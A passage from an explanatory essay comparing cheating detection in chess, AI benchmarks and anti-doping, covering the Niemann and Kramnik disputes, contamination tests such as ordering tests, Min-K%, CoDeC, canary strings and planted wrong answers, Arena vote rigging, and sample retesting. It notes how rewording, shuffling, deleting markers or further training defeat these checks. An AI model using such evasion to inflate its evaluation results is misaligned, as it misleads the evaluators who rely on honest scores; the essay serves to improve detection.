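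Nobody can search an online player's room. FIDE can require cameras, microphones and shared screens, but a second device out of view may still go unnoticed. Online platforms therefore rely more heavily on statistics. Chess.com, the largest, closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, according to Keren. That is about 0.6% of its roughly 200 million members a year, though many members rarely play and some of the closed accounts may belong to the same people.

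The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of Chess.com's accuracy. It would rise if the site caught more cheaters, if more people cheated, or if the site wrongly closed more accounts. Confessions are better evidence. In 2022 Chess.com said that four of the world's top 100 players had confessed to cheating on its site. But it has let players who confess open new accounts, which gives innocent players a reason to confess.

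### The Niemann dispute

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at a tournament in St Louis and withdrew the next day. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating over the board. Carlsen later said he believed that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

ChessBase (2022) reported that Regan analysed all of Niemann's games from the previous two years, online and in person. He found Niemann's play within the expected range for his rating, according to Time, but did not exonerate him. One would expect this result from an honest player, but also from someone who got help on a move or two per game.

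In October, Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, most recently in 2020. Chess.com considered his rapid rise over the board unusual but reported no direct evidence that he had cheated there. According to Time, Regan largely endorsed the report and was frustrated that Niemann's lawyers had "overstretched" his words to suggest otherwise. Although many people took the report to contradict Regan's analysis, the two mostly concerned different games, and Niemann could have cheated online at 17 and still played honestly over the board at 19.

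Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million that month. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023 without deciding whether Niemann had cheated, and the parties settled in August. Chess.com restored Niemann's account and stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game. In December, FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

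The affair produced no finding that Niemann had cheated over the board, and he had no way to prove that he hadn't. His past cheating made suspicion reasonable but did not establish what happened in St Louis. Carlsen's withdrawal let the public speculate before any official had examined the evidence.

### Kramnik's accusations

In 2023, Vladimir Kramnik, who beat Kasparov to become world champion in 2000, began publishing statistics about supposedly suspicious players. He focused on Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly event for players with official titles, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he posted a list of 12 top players under a similar heading. He often avoided accusing anyone directly and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

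According to FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* (2026), the federation's Fair Play Commission found that Kramnik's claims relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy and performance ratings. Regan and two other experts, David Smerdon and Jeff Sonas, objected that accuracy and performance ratings were unreliable as proof. Smerdon applied Kramnik's own settings to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found their streaks consistent with ordinary variation. The experts also agreed that the streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, one of Kramnik's main targets, were normal.

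Long winning streaks look more suspicious than they are because strong online players play so many games. A player who wins 90% of the time has only a 1.5% chance of winning the next 40 in a row. But over 10,000 games, that player can expect about 15 separate streaks of at least 40 wins. Calculating the probability of the best streak as if the player had no other chances to produce one makes it seem less likely than it was. This is called the look-elsewhere effect.

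Kramnik replied that he was studying "overperforming" streaks, not winning streaks, and that FIDE had ignored his offers to cooperate. But he didn't fully disclose his method, and he refused to answer the Fair Play Commission's questions because he disputed its authority.

The accusations did serious harm. The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that he had suffered panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and that his rating had fallen by 68 points. Friends of Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster whom Kramnik had repeatedly targeted, said he became obsessed with proving his innocence. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death but did not suggest that Kramnik had caused it.

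FIDE's management filed a complaint the next month. On 3 July 2026, the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. The three-member panel unanimously found him guilty of bullying and of failing to behave as a role model, and found by majority that he had made reckless or unfounded accusations.

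Khaled Arfa, who chaired the panel, dissented on the accusations. He argued that publishing statistics was not in itself an accusation, cited FIDE's earlier decision about Carlsen's withdrawal, and noted that other leading players had complained about cheating in Titled Tuesday. The majority replied that general concern about an event does not justify suspicion of a particular player, and that readers could easily see what Kramnik was implying. The majority's view seems right, because a list of names under the word "cheating" is an accusation even if the author tells readers to draw their own conclusions.

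World Chess reported that Kramnik rejected the decision and said FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns". He appealed to CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, and sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

### Secret methods and public names

The panel declined to decide whether Kramnik's method worked, because he hadn't disclosed enough of it, but still held him responsible for accusing people based on it. This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, because otherwise an accuser could protect a bad method from criticism by keeping it secret.

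Chess.com's methods are secret too. Oxera's *Computer move?* notes that the major platforms have not published the details of their detection systems. They have good reason, since a cheat who knew exactly what triggered an alarm could avoid triggering it. But the secrecy also prevents a player who loses an account from checking the calculation. Regan has published the general form of his model, so other statisticians can criticise it. A cheat who reads his papers still doesn't know what the arbiters will see in the playing hall.

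A platform could keep its method secret and let an independent expert test it under a confidentiality agreement. The expert would run it on games from closely supervised players and on games in which volunteers had cheated. The platform could then publish the false-positive rate and the detection rate without revealing what the method looks for. An accused player should also be able to have their own expert examine the evidence under the same terms.

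Even a well-tested method will sometimes flag honest people. FIDE therefore keeps complaints confidential until its Fair Play Commission has finished investigating, and its panel observed that nobody responsible for the other detection systems publishes named players' scores. Regan's screening test likewise shows arbiters whom to watch and doesn't produce a verdict. An innocent player loses almost nothing if an arbiter quietly watches them more closely for two rounds, but if a former world champion posts their name online, a later finding of innocence may not undo the damage.

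Officials also need to preserve the evidence. FIDE's management supported much of its complaint against Kramnik with links to social media posts. Because someone could delete or alter the posts before an appeal, the panel set aside evidence it found too unreliable. An organiser who applies similar tests to AI companies should save the answers, scoring code and calculation together so that an appeal panel can repeat the analysis on the same data.

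## Statistical detection in AI results

Regan can predict how often an honest player rated 2100 will match an engine because thousands of people play at about that level, have long rating histories and improve slowly. The organiser of an AI competition has far fewer entrants to compare, and each new model is in effect a player with no history. Even without cheating, AI models also improve by amounts that would be implausible for a chess player.

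### Why a sudden jump proves little

The best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in ARC Prize's Kaggle contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, although the organiser kept the puzzles hidden and ran every entry offline. A score can also jump without any change to the model. Soofi S, a language model released by a German research consortium in July 2026, at first scored 9.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems because the testing software cut off long solutions before they reached an answer. With a higher length limit, it scored 79.4% (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, 2026).

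When a developer cheats, most of the improvement may still come from legitimate training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a small model to reason, once with clean data and once with half of the test questions mixed in. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, its score rose from 2.5% to 24.8% with clean data and to 31.6% with contaminated data. An outsider would have seen a 29-point gain, about seven points of which came from cheating.

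Suppose that 30% of honest new models and 40% of contaminated ones improve by 20 points or more. If 10% of all new models are contaminated, an improvement of that size raises the probability of contamination to only 13%. Organisers therefore need more specific evidence that a model has seen the test.

### Searching the training data

An organiser with access to the training data can search it for the test problems. OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words when it trained GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. These searches miss reworded problems, as web searches for matching phrases do, and can flag harmless text, such as a Wikipedia article that a test quotes.

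Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these searches miss. They took 260 gigabytes of the public training data for the open model Olmo 3 and searched it for examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem, even if the wording differed. A program picked out the texts closest in meaning to each problem, and a language model judged whether they matched. The researchers found matches for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test and for all of those in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and no filter would have removed even 0.3% of the MBPP matches.

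The language model also made mistakes when checked against human labels, accepting up to 5.5% of the pairs that didn't match and missing 30% of one type of match. Even a correct match is not necessarily a leak. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, which programmers have been doing for decades, so we would expect a large collection of code to contain it.

Reworded problems can still raise scores a lot. The researchers mixed them into training data at about the rate they had found in Olmo 3's data, 4 in 10,000. Scores on a reasoning test called MuSR then rose by 10 to 11 points on problems that had no reworded copies in the training data. In another experiment, training on half of MuSR raised scores on both halves by about 20 points, so an organiser who compared the leaked half with the secret half would have seen no gap.

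### Looking for memory in a model's probabilities

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so anyone who can read these probabilities can calculate how likely the model finds a whole text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use this to find out whether a model has memorised the order of the problems in a published test file:

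1. Calculate the probability of the whole file in its published order.
2. Shuffle the problems *m* times and calculate the probability of each new order.
3. Count the shuffled orders that the model finds likelier than the published one. If there are *k*, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

If a model assigns none of 99 shuffled versions of a test file a higher probability than the original order, the p-value is 1%. A model that had never seen the file would produce this result one time in 100.

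Very small p-values would take billions of shuffles, so the researchers also devised a faster version. They split the file into *r* blocks and, for each block, subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. For a clean model, these differences should average zero. The test statistic is

*t* = (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √*r*).

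With 50 blocks, an average difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2, *t* is 2.1 and the p-value is about 2%.

Unlike most contamination tests, this one has a known false-positive rate, but that rate is only correct if the published order is arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several open models and flagged all but one at a threshold of 0.1%. One of the datasets, XQUAD, asks several questions about each passage. A model might assign a higher probability to the published order just because it keeps these questions together. An organiser can prevent this problem by shuffling the file before publishing it.

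To measure the detection rate, Oren and colleagues trained a model on data that contained ten test files, each repeated a known number of times. Their statistical test missed all three files that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 1 in 10 billion. The test became reliable at about four copies. An entrant could evade the test by shuffling or rewording the problems before training.

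Other tests look for text that a model finds suspiciously easy. Min-K%, for example, uses only the *E* least likely tokens in a text. *LNE-Blocking* (2025) gives the formula as

−(1/*E*) Σ log *P*(*yᵢ*),

where *P*(*yᵢ*) is the probability of each of those tokens. A low value suggests that the model has memorised the text, but simple text also gives low values, so the organiser needs a clean model for comparison.

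*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called CoDeC that reduces this problem. It measures the probability the model assigns to each item in a dataset, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. An example usually helps a model with unfamiliar material but tends to disrupt its recall of memorised text. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that become less likely when the other item comes first.

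The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, tried CoDeC on models whose training data they knew. In 99.9% of comparisons, it gave a dataset from the training data a higher score than one outside it. Three older tests, including Min-K%, did so in 76% to 90% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers treat scores above 80% as grounds for suspicion rather than proof, because training on similar material also raises the score. Most of the more than 40 recent models they checked scored well below that level.

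Detection methods that work on simple models may fail on models trained to reason. Wang and colleagues tried ten methods, not including CoDeC, on their contaminated model. The best could tell a leaked question from a clean one in 89% of comparisons. Most methods did worse after the model had a short period of further training, of a kind developers routinely use. The contaminated model still had an advantage after this training, averaging 45.6% across six tests, compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same training. When the researchers instead contaminated an advanced reasoning model in its last stage of training, nearly all the methods did little better than guessing.

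*DVD* (2026) found that training only on reworded benchmark questions inflated scores considerably, and that widely used detection tests did not reliably catch it. For models that also read images, *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) found that one older test gave weaker evidence of contamination as the contamination increased.

### Comparing old, new and altered problems

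Comparing scores on old and new problems, as the makers of GSM1k did with school arithmetic, needs only the model's answers. For scores *p*₁ on *n*₁ old problems and *p*₂ on *n*₂ new ones, the z-score is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

If a model scores 80% on 500 old problems and 74% on 500 new ones, the difference has a z-score of 2.3. The gap is probably not due to chance, but the new problems may be harder.

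Some performance gaps are large enough to see without a statistical test. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had found no contamination in GPT-4's results on a set of CodeForces problems. According to *Language model developers should report* (2024), GPT-4 was later found to solve ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models did about two points better, on average, on questions from papers published after their training data ended. They then turned abstracts from the same collection into fill-in-the-blank questions, and the three models they tested did slightly worse on the newer papers. Rewording a set of programming problems also removed a gap that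 earlier researchers had taken as a sign of contamination.

Altered problems, such as Štefánik and colleagues' mathematics templates, can expose memorised answers. In the study of models that read images, contaminated models did clearly worse on altered questions than on the originals, while clean models did not, and the drop grew with the amount of contamination. But Spiesberger and colleagues' results show that a model can also learn the general pattern of a test, and it may then do well on altered problems too.

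### Markers and wrong answers

An organiser can put a marker string, or canary, in every test file: a unique sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. Honest developers can search for the marker and remove the files before training, and a model that can reproduce it has probably trained on a test file. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this does nothing against developers who want to cheat, since they can delete the marker.

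*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, shows how to check for a marker by searching everything an entrant's system wrote, first for exact copies and then for near matches. Similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits needed divided by the length, so one wrong character in the 28-character marker gives 96%. But 22 of the characters spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", which leaves only six that are hard to guess. A model could reach 79% by following the naming pattern, without any exposure to the marker. The same marker appears in the public and private files, so a match doesn't show which of them leaked. A separate, fully random marker for each set of files would be better.

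Two students who make the same unusual mistakes have probably copied. Shared mistakes are weaker evidence among AI entrants, because many use the same underlying model or similar training data and so make the same mistakes without copying. Before treating a match as evidence, the organiser has to find out how often unrelated models give each wrong answer.

Planted mistakes avoid much of this problem. Suppose the organiser puts wrong answers to ten unscored problems in the answer file, and a clean model would give each of these answers 2% of the time. If the problems are independent, a clean model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving three or more of the planted answers. This can work even if a cheat has reworded the questions, but not if they have solved the problems again instead of copying the answers.

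Accidental mistakes in a test may serve the same purpose. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that passes such a test may have been lucky, or it may have seen the original fix.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related method, in which researchers hide one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Commercial models often reproduced the hidden option word for word. A capable model might work out some options from the others, and *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses whether recent models reason too well for such tests to separate reasoning from memory.

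| Test | What the organiser needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for overlaps | Training data | Rewording |
| Ordering test | Probabilities for a given text | Shuffling, rewording or too few copies |
| Min-K% | Probabilities for a given text | Rewording or further training |
| CoDeC | Probabilities for a given text | Innocent training on similar material, which also raises the score |
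| Old and new problems | Answers | Unequal difficulty or rewording |
| Marker strings | Answers or training data | Deleting the marker |
| Planted wrong answers | Answers | Solving the problems afresh |

None of these tests needs the model's weights, but an organiser who has them can calculate the probabilities without the company's help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises testers who find no contamination to say which method they used and what access they had, and not to present the result as evidence of clean training data.

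### The reworded GPQA questions

The developers of Soofi S wanted it to learn the format of common tests, so they prepared a dataset called QA-base from the practice questions of 25 benchmarks, reworded in English and German. Shortly after the release, outsiders who examined the dataset found reworded questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions that has no practice set. GPQA's publishers had put the whole test on the website Hugging Face under the default label "train", and the developers' software had selected files by label.

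The consortium confirmed the mistake and published a revised report. Droste and colleagues call the label an explanation, "not an excuse", and say checking it was their responsibility. They found the same error with three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model. They removed GPQA from the results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison and corrected the dataset. They also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests because it included GPQA.

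Nothing in the scores had suggested a problem. Late in training, the model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Its score on a programming test rose by 18.3 points over the same period, so the GPQA gain looked ordinary. An independent rerun wouldn't have helped either, because a contaminated model gets the same inflated score whoever runs the test. Epoch AI's finding that most developers' reported GPQA scores are close to its own measurements therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

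The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports the consortium's response. Nicolas Flores-Herr, one of the project's participants, correctly argued that the incident showed the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data were public. The consortium also said that Ellamind, one of its partners, had confirmed the model's results on private test data. This is less convincing, because two members of the core team that built the model work at Ellamind.

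The developers now accept only files on an approved list for each dataset, which should prevent a repeat. They also search the final training data for runs of words that match their tests. That search would probably have missed the GPQA questions, because those had been reworded.

### Companies that publish no data

Soofi-Project's *Soofi S Base* says that about 99% of the model's training mixture is publicly obtainable. Olmo 3's data are public too, and Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic logic test word for word in one of its datasets. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. Both teams had tried to keep test problems out. A company with secret data could easily have made the same mistakes, and outsiders would have had little chance of finding them.

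The failure to find test questions in closed models' data therefore does not show that those models are cleaner. Penalising only the contamination that outsiders can find also gives companies a reason to stop publishing. A fairer rule would require every entrant to report its own search for overlaps and would treat any result without such a report as unverified.

An auditor could check such a report without publishing the data. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors to convert their 260 gigabytes of data for the search, which would cost about $1,200 at $3 per processor-hour. That covered all of Olmo 3's later training data but only 1% of the much larger collection used earlier in training, so a full search could cost up to 100 times as much. The auditor could work on the company's premises and, for a sealed contest, bring in the problems only after the run.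 The company could still withhold an incriminating file, so the auditor would also need the training logs that list which files the company used.

### Fake votes

Leaderboards based on public votes are vulnerable in a different way, because people can vote dishonestly. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a program can identify models from their answers with very high accuracy. The researchers told Arena about this in August 2024, and Arena helped them simulate attacks.

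By a rough calculation, a manipulator needs few votes to raise a model's rank. Suppose a model wins half its votes and someone wants to raise that to 53%, a gap about as large as the one between first and fourth place among companies in March 2026. They would have to add fake wins equal to about 6% of the model's real votes. That is about 190 for a new model with 3,000 votes, and about 2,700 for a model with 43,000, the average on Arena's text leaderboard.

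An organiser can look for voters who always favour the same model. If a model normally wins half the time, an honest voter has about a one in a million chance of choosing it 20 times out of 20. But someone who spreads the votes over hundreds of accounts, or votes honestly most of the time, leaves no such pattern. *Leaderboard Hacking* suggests requiring verified accounts and preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting on them. Both measures make manipulation slower and more expensive.

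*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested several defences in simulations. Blocking users who kept casting the same vote worked against simple attacks, but not against attackers who varied their votes. Filtering out votes that contradicted the models' usual win rates made attacks less effective, but the strongest ones still moved a model up more than six places.

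Detecting suspicious votes for a company doesn't identify who cast them. They could come from the company itself, an enthusiastic fan or a rival who wants to get the company disqualified. The organiser should remove the votes and recalculate the ranking, but it needs other evidence before it punishes anyone.

### When to investigate and when to punish

Suppose an organiser tests 40 models, of which four are contaminated. A test with a detection rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag about three of the four and two of the 36 clean ones. With that many false positives, no entrant should lose a prize because of a flag alone, but the test reduces the number of models to investigate from 40 to about five. An organiser who finds a gap between a model's scores on old and new problems, a high CoDeC score or a cluster of shared mistakes should investigate by giving the model fresh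 problems and asking to see the training records.

Some results come close to proof that a model trained on the test. They include an exact copy of the test in the training data, a long random marker that the model reproduces without access to the files or the internet, and a tiny p-value on the ordering test for a file the organiser had shuffled. Any of these justifies withdrawing a score, as the Soofi developers did with their own GPQA result. But a ban should require evidence of intent, such as the disguised answers in the winning PetFinder entry.

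## Testing and retesting in anti-doping

Contamination tests for AI models are only a few years old, and nobody knows how many contaminated models they miss. Sports officials have drug-tested athletes for decades, and they keep old samples to retest with newer methods. Researchers have also asked thousands of athletes, in confidential surveys, whether they dope. The retests and surveys give a rough idea of how much cheating a large, well-established testing system can miss.

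### How testing works

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules for most international sport. A drug can help an athlete in training and leave the body before the competition, so officials also test athletes without warning between events. Athletes must report where officials can find them for one hour each day (Associated Press, *Olympic medalist hurdler Cyréna Samba-Mayela suspended for alleged missed doping tests*, 2026). Athletes could avoid a positive test by not answering the door, so three failures within 12 months count as a violation, even if the athlete has never tested positive. BIN 1230's *Gymnast Awarded Jordan Chiles' Olympic Bronze Suspended Two Years* (2026) reports one such case, that of the Romanian gymnast Ana Barbosu.

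Each sample goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a prohibited substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask for an analysis of the B sample. The case goes ahead if the B sample confirms the result or the athlete doesn't ask, according to the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2026), which runs the Olympic anti-doping programme. The B sample protects athletes from laboratory mistakes, but it doesn't help someone who swallowed a drug unknowingly, because both bottles will contain it.

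Such athletes are still responsible under strict liability, a principle that requires officials to prove only that the substance was present. In 2025 France's highest administrative court upheld this principle in three cases in which doctors had prescribed the drug but the athlete had no official exemption, according to the *Activity Report* (2026) of AFLD, the French anti-doping agency. The court allowed the penalty to reflect the athlete's degree of fault. New worldwide rules, in force from January 2027, are meant to deal better with unintentional doping.

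### The biological passport

Some doping leaves no foreign substance to find. In 2009 WADA introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, which has one module for blood and another for steroids, according to *Personalized Therapeutic Advances in Erythropoietin Signaling*. Officials measure the same markers repeatedly and look for values that are unusual for that athlete.

Suppose, with invented figures, that athletes' haemoglobin averages 150 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 11. One athlete's six readings average 140, and his readings normally vary with a standard deviation of 5. A new reading of 158 would be ordinary for athletes in general, but compared with his own history it has a z-score of

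(158 − 140) / (5 × √(1 + 1/6)) = 3.3.

(The square root allows for the uncertainty in an average of only six readings.) Illness or altitude training can also change the blood, so experts have to consider explanations other than doping. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* reports that officials have sanctioned more than 100 athletes on the basis of their profiles, and have caught others by using the profiles to decide whom to test.

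A biological passport works because an athlete's body changes slowly. A company's next model is supposed to be very different from its last one, so the method would suit only a model the company says it hasn't changed. An organiser could put the same questions to that model every month and investigate any shift in the pattern of answers.

### How many athletes dope

Laboratories found prohibited substances in 1.42% of 344,177 samples worldwide in 2018, according to WADA (2020). The rate was 0.80% of 288,865 samples in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*, and 0.78% in 2024, according to WADA figures that AFLD quotes. The mix of athletes and tests may have changed, so the fall doesn't prove that fewer athletes dope. Some positives also aren't violations. AFLD closed 25 cases in 2025, 16 of them because the athlete had a valid medical exemption.

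Surveys give much higher figures. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2011 survey of 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. The survey used randomised response, a technique that hides what any one person has admitted. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete said whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they said whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question they had answered.

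Suppose 460 of 1,000 athletes answer yes. About a third of them, or 333, got the birthday question, and about half of those, or 167, would truthfully say yes. The other 293 yeses must have come from the 667 athletes who got the doping question, so the estimated share of dopers is 293/667, or 44%. In general, if a share *y* of all athletes says yes, the estimate is

(*y* − 1/6) / (2/3).

The researchers estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. After allowing for athletes who may have misunderstood or ignored the instructions, they put the figures at no less than 30% and 45%.

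Athletes at both events also took a different survey, which asked how many of five statements were true, four about birthdays and one about doping. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) used these counts to estimate that only 21.2% and 10.6% had doped. They also estimated that 32% of the athletes at the World Championships hadn't followed the counting survey's instructions, and they warned against treating either survey's results as true rates. Most similar surveys of elite athletes have produced figures between 0 and 25%.

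Careless answers probably can't explain the high estimates. Athletes who tap "yes" or "no" at random pull the birthday survey's estimate towards 50%. If 20% of athletes did so and nobody doped, the survey would still estimate that 10% had doped. But almost four in five athletes would have to answer at random to raise a true rate of 21% to an estimate of 44%. Random answers also can't push an estimate above 50%, and the Pan-Arab Games estimate was higher than that. To inflate the estimates that much, athletes would have had to favour "yes" for some other reason.

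A more obvious problem with the counting survey is its estimate that only 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games used dietary supplements. The birthday survey's estimate was 70%, about what other studies of elite athletes have found. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) argue in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that athletes lost track while counting in their heads. When they allowed for this, the same answers implied that at least 37% and 40% had doped.

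| | World Championships, 2011 | Pan-Arab Games, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Birthday survey | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting survey, original analysis | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting survey, allowing for miscounts | At least 37% | At least 40% |

(The first row comes from *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review.)

The supplement question makes the lowest estimates hard to believe, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Petróczi and colleagues describe another study in which the two methods gave similar estimates for supplements (59% and 63%) but very different ones for doping (55% and 13%). Estimates from blood profiles average about 14%, but blood profiles miss many kinds of doping. All the surveys at these two events are 15 years old, so they can't show how common doping is now.

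Even the lower estimate for the World Championships is about 40 times the rate of positive tests there. That ratio overstates how much doping the tests miss, because the surveys asked about a whole year, while a drug test can detect a substance only for a limited time after use.

### Short windows and few tests

If a substance shows for *d* days and officials test an athlete on *n* random days a year, the chance of catching a single use is

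1 − (1 − *d*/365)^*n*.

With a three-day window and ten tests, the chance of being caught is about 8%. That is well below the 20% needed to deter the company in the earlier example, which had $20 million to gain and $80 million to lose.

| Days the substance shows | 3 tests a year | 5 tests a year | 10 tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| 30 | 23% | 35% | 58% |

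Ten tests a year is a high estimate. World Aquatics reports 5,345 samples from 1,786 athletes in 2025, an average of about three each. Athletics tests more before an Olympics. The track and field athletes who went to Paris in 2024 had an average of 5.4 tests in the preparation period, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU).

Someone who dopes regularly is much easier to catch. An athlete who doped 20 separate times in a year, with each use detectable for three days, would test positive on 60 days of the year, and ten random tests would catch them 83% of the time. But athletes can adapt by not doping when they expect a test, and by switching to substances that disappear sooner or that laboratories can't yet detect. An athlete who knew all ten test dates could reduce the 83% chance of being caught to zero. This is why the International Olympic Committee keeps its testing plan secret,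 as IOC (2017) explains.

Improving the laboratory method can help more than testing more often. For an athlete tested three times a year, the table shows a larger gain from extending the detection window from 3 days to 30 than from raising the number of tests to ten. Officials can also use the new method to retest any samples they have kept from athletes who already passed.

### Medals that changed hands years later

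The IOC kept samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics for eight years. It selected 1,053 of the 4,800 Beijing samples for retesting, and by November 2017 the retests had led to 65 cases. Five came from the first round, in 2009, and the other 60 came from the round that began in 2016, which used improved methods.

Laboratories retested 2,727 samples from the London 2012 Olympics and found 73 violations, according to the ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022). Athletes lost 31 medals, but the IOC reallocated 46, because a silver medallist who moves up to gold leaves a silver for someone else. Most of the cases came from a test that didn't exist in 2012, which detects long-lasting traces of steroids. Officials had chosen the samples partly by risk, so the 2.7% violation rate doesn't apply to all the athletes in London.

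Retests of the 2016 Rio samples have produced far fewer cases. ITA had reported ten positives by January 2026 and reported another in March (ITA, 2026). One reason is that the Rio laboratory already had the steroid-detection method behind most of the London cases (ITA, 2023). Retesting mainly catches people who cheated before a better method arrived, so if no new method arrives for a long time, retests will find few cases however many samples are stored.

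The limit for retesting is now ten years, and some cases take nearly that long. In September 2026 the Court of Arbitration for Sport disqualified the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov from the Rio Games, where he had finished 15th (the ITA announced the decision in October). A medallist could have collected a decade of sponsorship by then. Storing samples makes it more likely that cheats are caught, but it doesn't recover what they have already earned.

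Retesting also makes a clean set of results provisional. Officials took 3,053 samples from 1,848 athletes at the 2026 Winter Olympics, and by 1 April the International Testing Agency had asserted no anti-doping rule violations (ITA, 2026). The athletes may have been clean, stopped doping early enough to pass, or used something the laboratory couldn't detect. The samples will stay in storage for up to ten years in case later methods can detect doping that the first tests missed.

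### Tip-offs and police

Anti-doping officials catch more violations when they act on tips. In 2025 AFLD received 264 reports of doping, up from 177 the year before. It recommended 47 testing assignments based on these reports, which led to six positive tests and five other violations, such as refusing or evading a test. Its testing programme as a whole produced 92 positives from 11,159 samples, or 0.8%. The rates aren't directly comparable, because an assignment can involve several athletes, but the difference is large enough to matter.

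Anti-doping agencies also pass information to the police, who can search places that sports officials can't. In June 2025, after AFLD passed information to its German counterpart, police raided fitness stores in Berlin and seized large quantities of steroids and other drugs.

Still, 84% of AFLD's disciplinary cases rested on a positive test. Officials mostly use tip-offs to decide whom to test, then rely on the laboratory for proof. Investigations can also guide retesting. More than 500 of the London retests were connected with the inquiries into state-organised doping in Russia.

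### What an AI organiser could store

An AI organiser could do something similar by requiring each entrant to place evidence in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it under agreed conditions. The deposit would include:

1. the weights and all the software needed to run them;
2. the problems, answers, traces and scoring code from the run;
3. a list of hashes for every training file, with the training logs and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

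The entrant would encrypt its weights and split the key with the third party, so that neither could open the file alone. An entrant that refused to provide its half during an investigation would commit a violation, as an athlete does by refusing a drug test. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and storing it for ten years would cost about $4,800 at two cents per gigabyte a month.

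Digital evidence is easier to retest than urine, which runs out. The IOC avoids retesting a sample until a new method makes it worthwhile, but a competition organiser can examine copies of a file as often as it likes. For example, an organiser could run the CoDeC contamination test, which appeared in 2025, on a winner from 2023, but only if somebody had kept the model's weights. Outsiders have already re-examined old SWE-bench logs.

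Late findings matter less in AI than in sport, because companies replace their models within months and few customers will care about a model from three years ago. The penalty therefore has to fall on the company rather than the model. An organiser could hold back part of the prize for a year or two, and have entrants agree in advance to repay the rest and correct their advertising if a later check overturns the result.

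### Audits on unannounced days

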